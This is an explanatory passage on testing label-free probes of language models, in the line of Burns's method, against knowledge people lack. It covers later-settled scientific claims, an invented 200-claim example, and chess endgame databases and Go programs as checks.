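Only questions settled later can test a model against knowledge that people do not yet have. A commenter on Burns's plan suggested collecting undecided scientific claims that researchers expect to resolve soon. In an invented example with 200 claims, the expert consensus turns out to be right about 120, and the probe is right about 150. The two disagree on 60 claims, and the probe is right about 45 of these. A result this good would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 trials, so the probe must be reading something more accurate than the model's representation of the consensus. If the probe only matches the experts, the result is ambiguous, because the model's beliefs may be no more accurate than theirs. Researchers could avoid the wait by testing an older model on claims settled after its training data ended.

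Christiano wanted to know whether label-free methods work on programs that play Go, which did not learn from human sentences. Board games would also suit tests of language models. In chess, databases give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers could probe a model on positions that strong players misjudge and check the answers. The model would have to play well enough to judge these positions correctly and connect that skill to a sentence such as "White can force a win". If the probe's answers matched the players' mistakes, it might be detecting human opinion, or the model might never have made that connection.
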